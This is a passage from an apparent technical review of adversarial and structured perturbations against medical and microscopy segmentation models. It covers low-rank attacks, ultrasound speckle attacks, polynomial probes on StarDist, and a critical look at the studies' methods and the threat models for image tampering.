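### Low-rank perturbations

One can also treat the perturbation as a matrix with one entry per pixel and limit its rank. A rank-1 matrix is a vertical profile multiplied by a horizontal profile, and a matrix of rank r is a sum of r such products. For an N × N image, the perturbation is δ = UV, where U is N × r and V is r × N.

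Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024), in *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, observed that PGD perturbations of photographs mostly change only part of the image's singular values, which are the strengths of its rank-1 components. They therefore wrote a version of PGD that adjusts U and V instead of the pixels. They tested it on classifiers, with 5,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and 5,000 larger ones from ImageNet. Both attacks took ten steps and had the same Euclidean length. The percentage of images that kept their original label was:

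| Classifier | Rank 10% of maximum | 20% | 50% | Ordinary PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.0 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, one adversarially trained model | 88.6 | 87.1 | 86.1 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet, one adversarially trained model | 45.5 | 44.5 | 43.8 | 39.9 |

Limiting the rank weakened the attack only slightly, but a low rank is a looser restriction than it sounds. At 10% of the maximum rank, U and V together contain about a fifth as many numbers as the image, and at 50% they contain as many as the image. The search can also choose new profiles for every image, whereas with a fixed basis B, the available patterns are the same each time.

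Savostianova and colleagues also compared the attacks at equal nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, and the low-rank attack was clearly stronger. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, 71.8% of images kept their label under the low-rank attack at 10% of the maximum rank, compared with 85.0% under ordinary PGD. However, this comparison favours low rank. For a given nuclear norm, a perturbation with fewer nonzero singular values can have a larger Euclidean norm, so the low-rank attack may have been stronger because it changed the pixels more.

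Low-rank perturbations need not be smooth or resemble anything a microscope produces. A chequerboard that alternates from pixel to pixel has rank 1, although it is the sharpest pattern a pixel grid can hold. The practical benefit of low-rank perturbations is that they use less memory. At 10% of the maximum rank, the perturbations for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images took 19% of the storage space that PGD needed, and the computing time was about the same.

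In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason why perturbations should be low-rank. A classifier with C classes has C scores, so the gradient at each step of an attack is a combination of at most C patterns, one for each score. This is a strong restriction when there are 1,000 classes and 150,000 pixel values. It does not apply to segmentation, because a two-class mask of 65,536 pixels has 131,072 scores, more than the number of pixels in a greyscale image of the same size. The argument also concerns how many dimensions the gradients span, which is different from the rank of the perturbation as a matrix. Even a single gradient can have full rank when arranged as an image.

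### Speckle and frequency attacks on thyroid ultrasound

The most detailed recent test of structured attacks on medical segmentation used ultrasound images, not microscopy. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, used video clips of 192 thyroid nodules from 167 patients. They trained a U-Net on 140 nodules, chose the best version using another 21, and attacked the middle frame of each of the remaining 31 clips, scaled to 256 × 256 pixels.

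Their speckle attack imitates the grainy texture of ultrasound. It measures each pixel's distance from the model's predicted outline, generates random noise with roughly the statistics of real speckle, and smooths it slightly. It then multiplies the image by this noise, with the strongest effect near the outline. The search varies the noise's strength, the width of the affected band and the band's distance from the outline.

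The frequency attack splits the image into waves, randomly shifts the phases of those in a band of medium wavelengths, where much of the tissue's texture lies, and reassembles the image. The search varies the edges of the band and the size of the shifts.

Both attacks are black-box. Each could submit 500 images per clip, and it kept the perturbation that most reduced the Dice score. The search saw only the model's masks, but it compared them with the radiologists' outlines, which a real attacker would probably not have. For comparison, Dietrich and McShannon ran SimBA, a pixelwise black-box attack that changes one pixel value at a time by 0.05 and keeps the change if the Dice score falls. The averages were:

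| Perturbation | Dice | Similarity to clean image | Euclidean length | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | – | – | – |
| Speckle attack | 0.47 | 0.94 | 5.9 | 0.27 |
| Frequency attack | 0.65 | 0.82 | 5.0 | 0.09 |
| SimBA | 0.75 | above 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

The speckle attack lowered the Dice score the most, though the drop ranged from 0.04 on one clip to 0.78 on another. It made the model miss parts of nodules and label healthy tissue as nodule. The frequency attack lowered the Dice score less but made the images less similar to the originals, as measured by the structural similarity index. It changed texture across the whole image, while the speckle attack concentrated on the outline.

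Dietrich and McShannon suggest that perturbations designed for ultrasound may be much more effective than generic pixelwise ones. The comparison with SimBA doesn't support this well. SimBA's perturbation had a Euclidean length of 0.29 in steps of 0.05, so it changed only about 34 pixel values, and the speckle perturbations had about 400 times as much energy. The result shows that 500 queries are far too few for a search that changes one pixel at a time, but not how much damage a pixelwise perturbation could do with the same energy as the speckle ones.

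It is also unclear how much the search contributed. Dietrich and McShannon did not report the effect of a single random draw of speckle at the same strength, so the noise itself may have caused much of the damage. They trained the U-Net with random flips and rotations but no added noise, which may have left it especially sensitive to noise.

They then tested three defences that process the image before or during segmentation and need no retraining. Random preprocessing makes five copies of the image with slightly different sizes and amounts of blur, and averages the model's predictions. Denoising applies a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1 pixel and then replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. The ensemble makes five copies with random shifts, resizing, blur, noise and brightness, and gives more weight to predictions that agree with the majority. The Dice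 scores, with the average share of the lost Dice that each defence recovered, were:

| Defence | Clean images | Speckle attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.760 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Random preprocessing | 0.758 | 0.55 (29% recovered) | 0.67 (17%) |
| Denoising | 0.757 | 0.57 (36%) | 0.67 (21%) |
| Ensemble | 0.761 | 0.55 (28%) | 0.66 (8%) |

All three defences significantly improved the score under the speckle attack, but none did under the frequency attack. Dietrich and McShannon acknowledge that the frequency result is inconclusive. With 31 images, the test had less than a 5% chance of detecting improvements as small as those observed. The frequency attack had also lowered the score by only 0.11, which left less to recover. For random preprocessing, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.03 to +0.07, so the defence could have lowered the score slightly or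 recovered more than half of the loss.

Denoising raised recall, the share of true nodule pixels that the model found, from 0.68 to 0.75 under the frequency attack. It also raised recall on clean images, from 0.76 to 0.81, and lowered precision in both cases. Denoising apparently makes the model mark larger areas as nodule in both attacked and clean images, so the higher recall under attack is weak evidence that denoising removed the perturbation.

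### Generated changes in CT scans

One can train a network to produce the patterns instead of choosing them by hand. *Intelligent image synthesis to attack a segmentation CNN using adversarial learning* (Chen, Bentley and colleagues, 2019) does this for computed tomography (CT) scans of the abdomen. From each scan, its network produces two smooth fields, one that moves each pixel slightly and one that adds a change in brightness. A second network is trained to distinguish the altered scans from real ones, which pushes the first to make plausible changes. The training objective also rewards a set amount of disagreement between the masks before and after the change.

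Chen and colleagues trained a U-Net on 60 patients and tested the attack on 75 others. For one setting of the target disagreement, they also reported the effect of each field alone. The Dice scores in percent were:

| Perturbation | Pancreas | Kidneys | Liver | Spleen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Deformation only | 70.5 | 82.0 | 75.1 | 70.5 |
| Brightness field only | 68.2 | 88.3 | 50.1 | 46.9 |
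| Both | 53.6 | 60.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |

For every organ, the two fields together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The average pixel changed by only 0.074 standard deviations of the scan's brightness, so even small, smooth changes can be very harmful to a medical U-Net. The effect of the deformation is harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues do not describe moving the reference outlines along with the organs. Some of the apparent error may come from the U-Net correctly outlining an organ in its new position.

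### Does a smooth perturbation resemble a real one?

Advocates of structured perturbations can point out that lenses, lamps and stains never change each pixel independently. A model's response to smooth fields, blur kernels and colour shifts should therefore predict its behaviour in a laboratory better than its response to pixelwise PGD does.

Optical aberrations fit this argument best. The light that forms an image passes through the circular opening of the objective, and an aberration delays it more in some parts of the circle than in others. Microscopists write the pattern of delays as φ = Σ aₙZₙ, where the Zₙ are Zernike polynomials, a standard set of smooth patterns on a disc. One or two coefficients aₙ describe each familiar aberration, such as astigmatism or coma. The delays determine the point spread function through a Fourier transform, and the point spread function determines the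 blur. Peng and colleagues used Zernike terms 4 to 18, so 15 coefficients described all their simulated aberrations.

Their tests on fluorescent nuclei show how differently models respond to one such family. For four versions of Mask R-CNN, average precision (out of 100) under astigmatism was:

| Backbone | Clean | Amplitude 0.2 | Amplitude 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 41.4 | 34.4 | 28.7 |
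| VGG19 | 40.9 | 39.5 | 38.6 |
| Swin-T | 42.8 | 41.7 | 36.0 |
| Swin-S | 44.3 | 43.2 | 36.6 |

The first two models differ by half a point on clean images and by ten points at the highest amplitude. A single kind of aberration can therefore reveal, without any adversarial search, a difference that is not apparent from scores on clean images. Peng and colleagues set the amplitudes in steps or drew them at random, so these figures describe typical rather than worst-case aberrations.

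The example also shows that a smooth perturbation is not necessarily realistic. Zernike polynomials describe an aberration when they represent delays of light inside the objective. Adding the same polynomials to the brightness of the finished image produces a soft shading that no aberration causes. This shading might resemble stray light or uneven background, but it differs from uneven illumination, which multiplies the signal and so leaves black areas black.

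Even a simulation based on optics can fail to match any real instrument. For the LIVECell images, Peng and colleagues list a numerical aperture of 1.35 and a refractive index of 1 in their table. They define the numerical aperture as the refractive index multiplied by the sine of an angle, so it cannot exceed the refractive index. Unless the table contains a misprint, no objective could have produced those blur kernels.

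A perturbation can also be physically possible and still almost never occur by accident. In *Light Lies*, Kim, Kim and Song (2021) put a spatial light modulator inside a camera system. This device delays light by a different amount at each of its pixels. They computed a pattern of delays for each of ten everyday objects and photographed each object with its pattern applied. Two classifiers each identified all ten objects correctly without the patterns and none with them. Defocus, astigmatism and spherical aberration each caused no errors in one classifier and one error in the other, at strengths that left the images about as similar to the originals as the computed patterns did.

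The modulator had 224 × 224 pixels, so its patterns could be far more intricate than a sum of a few Zernike terms. They also had to be tailored to both the photograph and the model. In simulations with 1,000 photographs, the computed patterns cut one classifier's accuracy from 90% to 33%, while random patterns that distorted the images about as much left it at 89%. Patterns computed for one model left the accuracy of the others between 78% and 86%. Kim and colleagues note that some biomedical imaging systems already contain such modulators, which makes deliberate tampering conceivable. But their results don't suggest that a misaligned lens would produce similar patterns.

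These experiments used classifiers, which may tolerate mild blur better than segmentation models because they do not need to locate edges. The experiments still separate two properties that the argument for studying structured perturbations tends to combine, namely passing through real optics and resembling ordinary optical faults. The damaging perturbations passed through real optics, but those that resembled ordinary optical faults had little effect.

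### Surviving a filter

Microscope images often pass through a filter before segmentation, and a filter that removes fine grain weakens smooth perturbations less than pixel-level noise. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1 pixel keeps only about 28% of the amplitude of noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, but 93% of the amplitude of a wave with 16 cycles across a 256 × 256 image.

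The ultrasound study provides only weak support for this argument. Its speckle noise was smooth enough that the blur in the denoising defence would remove less than a fifth of its amplitude, which may be why the defence recovered only about a third of the lost Dice. The frequency attack used waves ranging from those the blur would barely affect to those it would almost completely remove. The two attacks therefore don't represent fine and coarse perturbations, and the difference in how well they withstood the defences could be due to chance.

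A different filter would reverse the advantage: many microscopists subtract a smooth estimate of the background, which would remove much of a slow additive pattern but leave a pixelwise perturbation nearly intact. An attacker who knows which filter is used can also include it in the search and find pixelwise changes that survive it. Dietrich and McShannon did not let their attacks adapt to the defences, so their recovery figures are probably optimistic for both kinds of perturbation.

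### Searching without gradients

Having few coefficients helps most when the search cannot compute a gradient directly. Estimating one by changing one number at a time takes one model run for the starting image and one for each number. That is 65,537 runs for the pixels of a 256 × 256 image, 1,169 for a family with 1,168 dimensions and 16 for 15 Zernike coefficients. A search over Zernike coefficients could therefore target Cellpose's final cell masks, even though the post-processing that produces them is not differentiable.

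Liu and colleagues measured such reductions in queries on photograph classifiers. They computed gradients for a separate reference model on 9,000 photographs and trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input into a short code and reconstruct it. Their attack searches over codes instead of pixels. On bird photographs, an existing attack that uses only the predicted label needed about 10,000 queries to reduce a model's accuracy to 66%. With the learned codes, it needed fewer than 1,000, and the median length of the shortest successful perturbation fell from 2.64 to 0.82.

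Much of the benefit came from the choice of family, since searching fewer dimensions is only useful if they contain harmful perturbations. On photographs of cars, the median length fell only from 2.94 to 2.51. When Liu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, which finds the fixed patterns that account for most of the variation in the gradients, the attack did about as well as with no restriction.

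Object F1, a cell segmentation score, is also hard to use in the search because it changes only when an object's IoU crosses the threshold. A small change to one coefficient will often leave the score the same, which gives the search no information. The average IoU over the objects would be more informative.

### Diagnosing and correcting the change

If a few coefficients describe a perturbation, a microscopist might estimate them and undo the change. This can work for aberrations, as Nguyen and colleagues showed by estimating the blur and reversing it before segmentation.

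Identifying the aberration is hard, even though only a few coefficients describe it. Peng and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the type and amplitude of an aberration from an image of its point spread function, obtained by photographing tiny fluorescent beads. The version they chose identified the type 56% of the time and the amplitude 59% of the time. It distinguished single from mixed aberrations with 63% accuracy. The test set contained 20 single and 200 mixed aberrations, so if accuracy here means the share of correct answers, always answering "mixed" would have scored 91%. Most of the confusion was at low amplitudes, where the aberrations look alike and, as Peng and colleagues point out, affect segmentation in much the same way.

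For additive patterns, the difficulty is that the specimen has smooth variations of its own. Measuring how much of each pattern the perturbed image contains gives

Bᵀx′ = Bᵀx + c,

and the first term, the clean image's own share of the patterns, is unknown. A bright haze on the left could be a perturbation, or there could be more cells on that side. If the same lighting affects hundreds of images, averaging them reveals the part that they share. That would not help against a pattern computed separately for each image.

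Correction has limits even with the exact coefficients, because reversing a blur amplifies noise and brightening a dim corner leaves it noisy.

### How the choice of family decides the result

If a structured family lies within a pixelwise budget, its most harmful member cannot do more damage than the most harmful pixelwise perturbation within that budget. A model that withstands the family may therefore still fail under a pixelwise attack of the same size. Even a slightly wider family can do much more damage. In the CT experiment, the U-Net's Dice score on the liver was 75% under deformations alone, but fell to 11% when a brightness field was also allowed.

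In practice, a structured search can find more damaging perturbations than a pixelwise one if the pixelwise search is weak or has few queries, as with SimBA. A fair comparison would give both searches the same perturbation energy and enough steps for their results to level off. If the pixelwise attack then does far more damage, the model depends on fine patterns that ordinary lenses and lamps are unlikely to disturb in the same harmful way. If both attacks do similar damage, the model is sensitive to smooth changes, which is more worrying for everyday imaging.

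The opposite mistake is to choose a family because a model fails on it and then present the failure as typical. Kim and colleagues could have reported a harmless optical family by allowing only a few smooth aberrations, or a very damaging one by allowing an arbitrary pattern of delays. Measuring the family reduces this freedom. A laboratory could record its microscope's illumination on an empty slide over several months, or its aberrations with fluorescent beads, and use the variation to set the patterns in B and realistic limits on their coefficients. The worst case within those limits would apply to that microscope and would probably need measuring again after a change of objective.

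## Polynomial perturbations of the StarDist nucleus model

In 2025, Jain and colleagues tested StarDist with polynomial perturbations. They searched for faint polynomial patterns that improved StarDist's masks when subtracted from an image, using hand-drawn masks as the reference. They then subtracted the same patterns from new images and recorded which nuclei changed in the masks. If a nucleus moves, vanishes or merges with another, StarDist has probably segmented it wrongly, and a biologist should check it first. Jain and colleagues call the patterns "polynomial defences", but on new images the patterns only help to find errors, not correct them.

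The idea came from work on denoisers, networks that remove noise from images. Jain, Shao and colleagues (2022) proved that some noise patterns make a denoiser add noise instead of removing it, and they traced this to the instability of inverse problems. In their experiments, neither adversarial retraining nor conventional filtering solved the problem, so they fitted a polynomial to the harmful pattern and subtracted it from the noise. For segmentation, they reversed the procedure by computing the pattern from the polynomial's coefficients and searching for coefficients that improved the mask.

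### Seventy-three numbers per block

Jain and colleagues cut each 256 × 256 image into 4 × 4 blocks of 64 × 64 pixels, or into 8 × 8 blocks of 32 × 32 pixels. Each block has its own polynomial Q(x, y), where x and y run from −1 to 1 across the block. The polynomial is a sum of terms xⁱyʲ, and its degree limits which exponents may occur. With two variables, a degree of 9 can mean several things:

| Type of degree | Condition on the exponents | Number of terms |
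|---|---|---|
| Total | i + j ≤ 9 | 55 |
| Euclidean | i² + j² ≤ 81 | 73 |
| Maximum | i ≤ 9 and j ≤ 9 | 100 |

Jain and colleagues used the Euclidean degree, which gives 73 terms per block. As i goes from 0 to 9, the number of possible values of j is 10, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 1. An image with 16 blocks therefore has 1,168 coefficients and an image with 64 blocks has 4,672, compared with 65,536 pixels.

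The use of Euclidean degree follows Trefethen (2016), *Multivariate polynomial approximation in the hypercube*. In a square, polynomials of a given total degree can represent detail about 1.4 times finer along the axes than along the diagonals, and the reverse holds for maximum degree. Euclidean degree gives the same resolution in every direction, which suits nuclei because their edges face all directions. In two dimensions, it reduces the number of terms from 100 for maximum degree 9 to 73. Trefethen calculated that the reduction can reach a factor of about 400 in ten dimensions. For images, most of the reduction comes from stopping at degree 9.

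The coefficients of the terms xⁱyʲ would be awkward to search. Near the middle of a block, x⁸ is almost zero, while near the edge x⁷ and x⁹ are almost the same, so a change in one coefficient can have hardly any effect or nearly cancel a change in another. Jain and colleagues instead describe each polynomial by its values at 73 points, or nodes. They write it as

Q = c₁L₁ + c₂L₂ + … + c₇₃L₇₃,

where each Lagrange polynomial Lₖ equals 1 at node k and 0 at the other 72 nodes. The coefficient cₖ is then simply the value of Q at node k. Setting one coefficient to 0.02 and the rest to zero gives a pattern with a value of 0.02 at one node and zero at all the others, with ripples in between.

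The nodes come from a 10 × 10 grid with coordinates cos(kπ/9), for k from 0 to 9. These Chebyshev–Lobatto nodes are closer together near the edges of the block. In a block 64 pixels wide, neighbouring nodes are about 2 pixels apart at the edges and 11 in the middle. With evenly spaced nodes, a polynomial of high degree can have moderate values at every node and still oscillate widely between the outer ones (Runge's phenomenon). Hecht, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multivariate Newton Interpolation in Downward Closed Spaces Reaches the Optimal Geometric Approximation* that Chebyshev nodes avoid this. Moderate coefficients in the search therefore produce a moderate pattern.

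Polynomial fits to pixels can become unstable because pixels are evenly spaced. Thekke Veettil, Zheng and colleagues (2022) describe this instability in *Multivariate Polynomial Regression of Euclidean Degree Extends the Stability for Fast Approximations* and report that polynomials of Euclidean degree resist it best. The search on StarDist avoids the problem because it doesn't fit polynomials to pixels. It computes the pixel values of a 64 × 64 block by multiplying the 73 coefficients by a fixed matrix with 4,096 rows.

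The patterns are smooth within each block but can jump at the borders, because the construction does not make neighbouring polynomials agree there. StarDist may have reacted partly to these jumps. Along any row of pixels in a block, a polynomial of degree 9 changes sign at most nine times, so its ripples are typically about 7 pixels wide in the larger blocks and half that in the smaller ones. The mathematical theory shows that such polynomials approximate smooth functions efficiently, but it does not guarantee that smooth patterns are the ones that move StarDist's outlines.

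### Searching for patterns that improve the mask

For each image, Jain and colleagues looked for the coefficients c that minimise

loss(c) = −F1(reference mask, StarDist(image − Q_c)),

where Q_c is the pattern that the coefficients produce. They began with 450 training images from the 2018 Data Science Bowl, a nucleus segmentation contest, and cropped them to 256 × 256 pixels. They kept the 280 on which StarDist had an object F1 below 0.9 at an IoU threshold of 0.75, and computed one pattern for each.

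Because object F1 has no useful gradient, Jain and colleagues ran a black-box search with Hyppopy, a toolbox from the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) for tuning the settings of learning algorithms. Hyppopy proposes coefficients, runs the model and uses the score to choose the next coefficients. DKFZ's *Welcome to Hyppopy’s documentation!* (2019) lists solvers that include random search and interfaces to the optimisers Hyperopt and Optuna.

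Such a search is feasible because there are only 1,168 coefficients, though that is still a large number for a tool of this kind. The blocks may help because StarDist's prediction for a nucleus depends mostly on nearby pixels, so a search could improve the pattern in one region without worsening it in another. Jain and colleagues do not report which solver they used or how many times they ran StarDist per image, so readers can't tell how close their patterns come to the best that the family allows.

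An image-by-image plot shows that the patterns clearly raised StarDist's F1 on the 280 images, but it gives no average. Some improvement was to be expected, since the search had access to the correct answer and could adjust more than a thousand numbers for each image. The strict IoU threshold also made gains easier. In an image with 20 nuclei, increasing one outline's IoU from 0.74 to 0.76 could raise F1 from 0.85 to 0.90.

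Jain and colleagues describe the patterns as very faint. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, their average strength was 0.005, compared with an average image brightness of 0.09. However, the largest value in any pattern was 0.25, about eight times the usual budget of 0.03 for pixelwise attacks and nearly three times the average brightness. The typical change was also larger than 0.005 if positive and negative values cancelled in the average. Their definition requires a defence to be no stronger than the noise already in the image, but nobody knows that noise exactly in a real image, and the loss does not penalise strength.

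### Flagging nuclei that move

On a new image there is no reference mask, so one can't search for a pattern that improves it. Jain and colleagues reused the 280 old patterns as probes instead. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Run StarDist on the image and draw a box round each nucleus it finds. Record six numbers for each box: the coordinates of its top-left corner, its centre and its bottom-right corner.
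2. Subtract one of the patterns at 70% of its strength, run StarDist again, and record the new boxes.
3. Compare the old and new boxes. The distance between two boxes is the Euclidean distance between their lists of six numbers. If an old box is more than 15 from its new counterpart, flag it as a possible false positive.
4. If a new box appears where StarDist originally found only background, flag it as a possible missed nucleus.
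5. Repeat this for all 280 patterns, and merge flags for missed nuclei that overlap by more than a set ratio (1.7).

The third step of the printed pseudocode compares every old box with every new one. As written, this would flag almost every nucleus in the image, because most pairs of boxes are far apart. The program presumably compares each old box only with the nearest new one.

With a threshold of 15, a nucleus must move about 9 pixels sideways to be flagged, because a sideways shift of d pixels changes three of the box's six numbers by d and gives a distance of √3 · d. If two touching nuclei, each 20 pixels wide, merge, one edge of each nucleus's box moves by 20 pixels and the centre by 10, which gives a distance of 22 and a flag. But if the outline of a 20-pixel-wide nucleus shrinks by two pixels all round, the distance is only 4, so the nucleus is not flagged even though its measured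 area has fallen by 36%. The method therefore detects nuclei that appear, vanish, merge or split, but mostly misses errors in their outlines.

Any one of the 280 patterns can flag a nucleus. If a correctly segmented nucleus had a one in a thousand chance of moving that far under each pattern, independently of the others, its chance of a false flag would be 24%. The method can work only if correctly segmented nuclei almost never move that far, while badly segmented ones do so under at least one pattern.

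### Correct and false flags

Jain and colleagues applied the algorithm to 80 new fluorescence images and to images of stained tumour tissue from a dataset called MoNuSeg. For comparison, they replaced the polynomials with 280 random patterns of Gaussian or Poisson noise and tuned the settings separately for each. Precision is the share of flags that marked a real error:

| Images | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Gaussian and Poisson noise |
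|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 fluorescence images with F1 above 0.95 | about 15 | 5 | 75% | none correct, at least 2 wrong per image |
| 30 fluorescence images with F1 below 0.95 | 65 | 25 | 72% | fewer than 1 correct and more than 5 wrong per image |
| 45 MoNuSeg images | 215 | 120 | 64% | fewer than 2 correct and more than 6 wrong per image |

The noise patterns had a precision of 0% on the well-segmented images, below 17% on the harder ones and below 25% on the tissue. The polynomials did much better in every group. Their precision on the well-segmented images rests on only 20 flags, so even if the flags were independent, the true value could plausibly lie between 53% and 89%. The result is still impressive, because StarDist had made so few mistakes on those images that nearly all randomly placed flags would have been wrong.

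Precision doesn't measure how many errors the method missed. That requires recall, the share of all StarDist's errors that were flagged, which Jain and colleagues do not report. Suppose each of the 30 harder images contained 20 nuclei and had an F1 of 0.9. Each image would then have two false positives and two missed nuclei, making 120 errors in total, and the 65 correct flags would have found about half of them. The share would be smaller if the images were more crowded or the scores lower. For the well-segmented images, Jain and colleagues mention an F1 of 1.0 in connection with the correct flags. If they mean that correcting the flagged nuclei would make all 50 masks perfect, the method missed no errors in those images.

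It is also unclear which fluorescence images they tested. They say they split the 80 images equally between a validation set, which they used to choose the settings, and a test set. Yet they report results for "80 test images", so the totals may include the 40 they used for tuning. With only three settings to tune, this probably inflated the results only a little. The dataset they describe also has only 50 test images besides the 450 for training. The remaining 30 could be extra crops, or training images StarDist had already learned from.

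The model had an F1 below 0.9 on 62% of the training images but above 0.95 on 62% of the 80 new images. Networks rarely do so much better on new images than on their training images. Perhaps Jain and colleagues used a lower IoU threshold for the new images. The matching function in the StarDist software uses 0.5 by default. The threshold also determines whether a flag on a badly drawn nucleus counts as correct.

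### The tissue images

The MoNuSeg test used both a different kind of image and a different model. The images show tissue stained with haematoxylin and eosin, which colour the nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. Jain and colleagues used a version of StarDist made for such images. They cut nine pieces of 256 × 256 pixels from each of 30 large images, used 20% of the pieces to tune the settings, and evaluated the results on 45 of the remaining pieces. They reused the 280 patterns from the fluorescence images and subtracted each from the red, green and blue channels. The best settings were a distance threshold of 24, a pattern strength of 60% and an overlap ratio of 2.5. At that distance threshold, a merger of two touching nuclei 20 pixels wide would no longer be flagged.

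The model had probably been trained on the test images. According to StarDist's documentation, this version was trained on the MoNuSeg training set and one other dataset, and Jain and colleagues took their 30 images from the same MoNuSeg set. A model usually makes fewer mistakes on images it was trained on, and the remaining mistakes may be unusual, for instance on nuclei that even the annotators found doubtful. The test therefore provides less evidence about unfamiliar tissue than it seems to.

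Jain and colleagues judged these flags by eye. They found that they could not feasibly compare them automatically with the reference masks because the annotations were ambiguous and some appeared to be wrong. This may well be true of crowded tissue, and they suggest that their method could help to correct such masks. But they do not say whether the judge knew which kind of pattern had produced each flag, and a judge who knows that a nucleus moved under a polynomial pattern may be quicker to call it an error. If a fifth of the 215 flags judged correct were really matters of opinion and were counted as wrong, the precision would fall from 64% to 51%.

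### Smoothness or optimisation

Jain and colleagues attribute the success to their polynomial patterns, which differ from the noise in two ways. They vary smoothly within each block, and they come from a search that improved StarDist's masks. We can't tell which difference matters without testing smooth patterns that no search had selected.

There is reason to suspect that the search matters little. A pattern improves the mask of one training image because it brightens or darkens particular places, such as the gap between two nuclei. In a new image the nuclei are elsewhere, so the pattern falls on them more or less at random. The tissue test used images that differed even more from the training image. Nuclei are bright on a dark background in fluorescence images but darker than their surroundings in stained tissue, so a pattern that made a nucleus stand out in one could make it fade in the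 other. The patterns still had a precision of 64%.

The search may still have given the patterns some general property, such as ripples of the width to which StarDist is most sensitive, or a strength just sufficient to change the detection of doubtful nuclei. One could test this by drawing the 73 coefficients of each block at random, with the same average strength, and running the detection again. An even simpler test, for any effect of position, would be to rotate the 280 existing patterns by 90 degrees. If random polynomials worked as well, laboratories could use the method without hand-drawn masks or a computationally intensive search.

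The polynomials affected the model more than both the weaker Gaussian noise and the stronger Poisson noise, so overall strength probably doesn't explain the difference. Jain and colleagues measured strength with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls by 10 decibels when a pattern's energy grows tenfold. The ratio averaged 64.1 decibels for the polynomials, 66.9 for Gaussian noise and 54.6 for Poisson noise. A typical Gaussian pattern therefore had about half the energy of a polynomial one, and a typical Poisson pattern about nine times as much. The absolute strengths are less certain, because a ratio of 64.1 decibels implies a typical change of about 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to reconcile with the average of 0.005 reported for the same patterns.

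On the 50 well-segmented images, each kind of noise produced at least 100 false flags, compared with 5 for the polynomials. Because Jain and colleagues tuned the distance threshold separately for each kind of pattern, these counts compare three detectors. Noise may have triggered flags with much smaller movements of the nuclei, so the counts do not show that StarDist is more sensitive to grain than to smooth changes.

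Random noise is also a weak baseline, because established methods can find doubtful nuclei without perturbing the image. Siddiqui, Starke and Steinbach (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Instance Segmentation with Star-convex Shapes*, obtained several masks for the same image by either switching off random parts of StarDist at each run or training several copies of it. They calculated the certainty of each nucleus by multiplying the share of runs that found it by the average IoU between the individual outlines and their median. A nucleus found in 15 of 20 runs with an average IoU of 0.9 has a certainty of 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. This product matched the model's actual accuracy better than either factor alone, and the separately trained copies worked best.

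Jain and colleagues did not compare their flags with this method or with the object probability that StarDist already computes for every nucleus. Their approach works with an existing model without retraining, but it requires 280 extra runs per image. Their flags are also all-or-nothing. Counting how many of the 280 patterns move a nucleus would give a graded score, as Siddiqui and colleagues have, and a biologist could then check the least stable nuclei first.

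### Evidence about fragility and deliberate harm

Large changes seem to be concentrated in nuclei that StarDist had already segmented wrongly. On the fluorescence images, about 80 of the 110 flags marked real errors. This fits the idea that outlines move easily where the margin between nucleus and background is small, since a small margin also makes errors more likely. It also fits the inverse-problem explanation, because some of these nuclei may be truly ambiguous, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

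Most nuclei, by contrast, withstood all 280 patterns. The 50 well-segmented images produced only about 20 flags in total. The MoNuSeg images contain about 22,000 annotated nuclei, or roughly 2,000 in the 45 judged pieces if the nuclei are evenly spread. Even if each of the 335 flags marked a different nucleus, about five-sixths of the nuclei would have none. StarDist therefore appears fairly stable against faint smooth patterns made for other images, but the flags mark only large movements. Smaller shifts, which are not counted, could still distort measurements of area or brightness.

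This stability may not extend to a pattern computed for a specific image. On the 280 training images, tailored patterns raised the score, but pushing a borderline nucleus over an IoU threshold may be much easier than deleting one that StarDist outlines well. Jain and colleagues did not search for patterns that make the mask worse, so they did not measure how much a polynomial of a given strength could lower F1.

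The same tools could supply that figure. One would reverse the sign of the loss, so the search minimizes F1 instead of maximizing it, and cap the pattern's strength at several levels. An attacker would not need a hand-drawn mask, because StarDist's own mask of the clean image could serve as the reference.

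## Attack, accident and measurement error: what is at stake in microscopy

A laboratory might worry about small changes to its images because someone could tamper with them, an ordinary change of microscope, operator or stain could make the model fail, or errors in the segmentation masks could produce a false biological result. Each worry needs its own evidence. An attack that ruins a mask proves only that a harmful perturbation exists, not that anyone would use it, that it could arise by accident, or that the errors would change a conclusion.

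### Who could tamper with an image

A microscope image usually passes from the camera to the control software, then to a file server and the segmentation program. Anyone with write access along the way can alter it. Changing a single file may be enough to affect many images, because many systems correct uneven lighting by dividing every image by a stored picture of the illumination. A pattern hidden in that picture would affect all later images.

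Money is an obvious motive for an attack. Finlayson and Kohane (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, fooled classifiers in three clinical fields and argued that medicine combines strong incentives for fraud with weak technical protection. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) adds drug and device approvals to the possible targets. Such approvals are probably the closest case to microscopy, since a company could profit from masks that make its own compound look effective or a rival's look useless.

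The usual objection to treating adversarial attacks as a threat is that outsiders can't reach the images. Heckel and colleagues consider such attacks "not a major concern" for clinical MRI because the systems are typically closed and require a password. In *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn of misdiagnosis and insurance fraud but concede that it is hard to imagine how anyone would carry out such attacks in practice.

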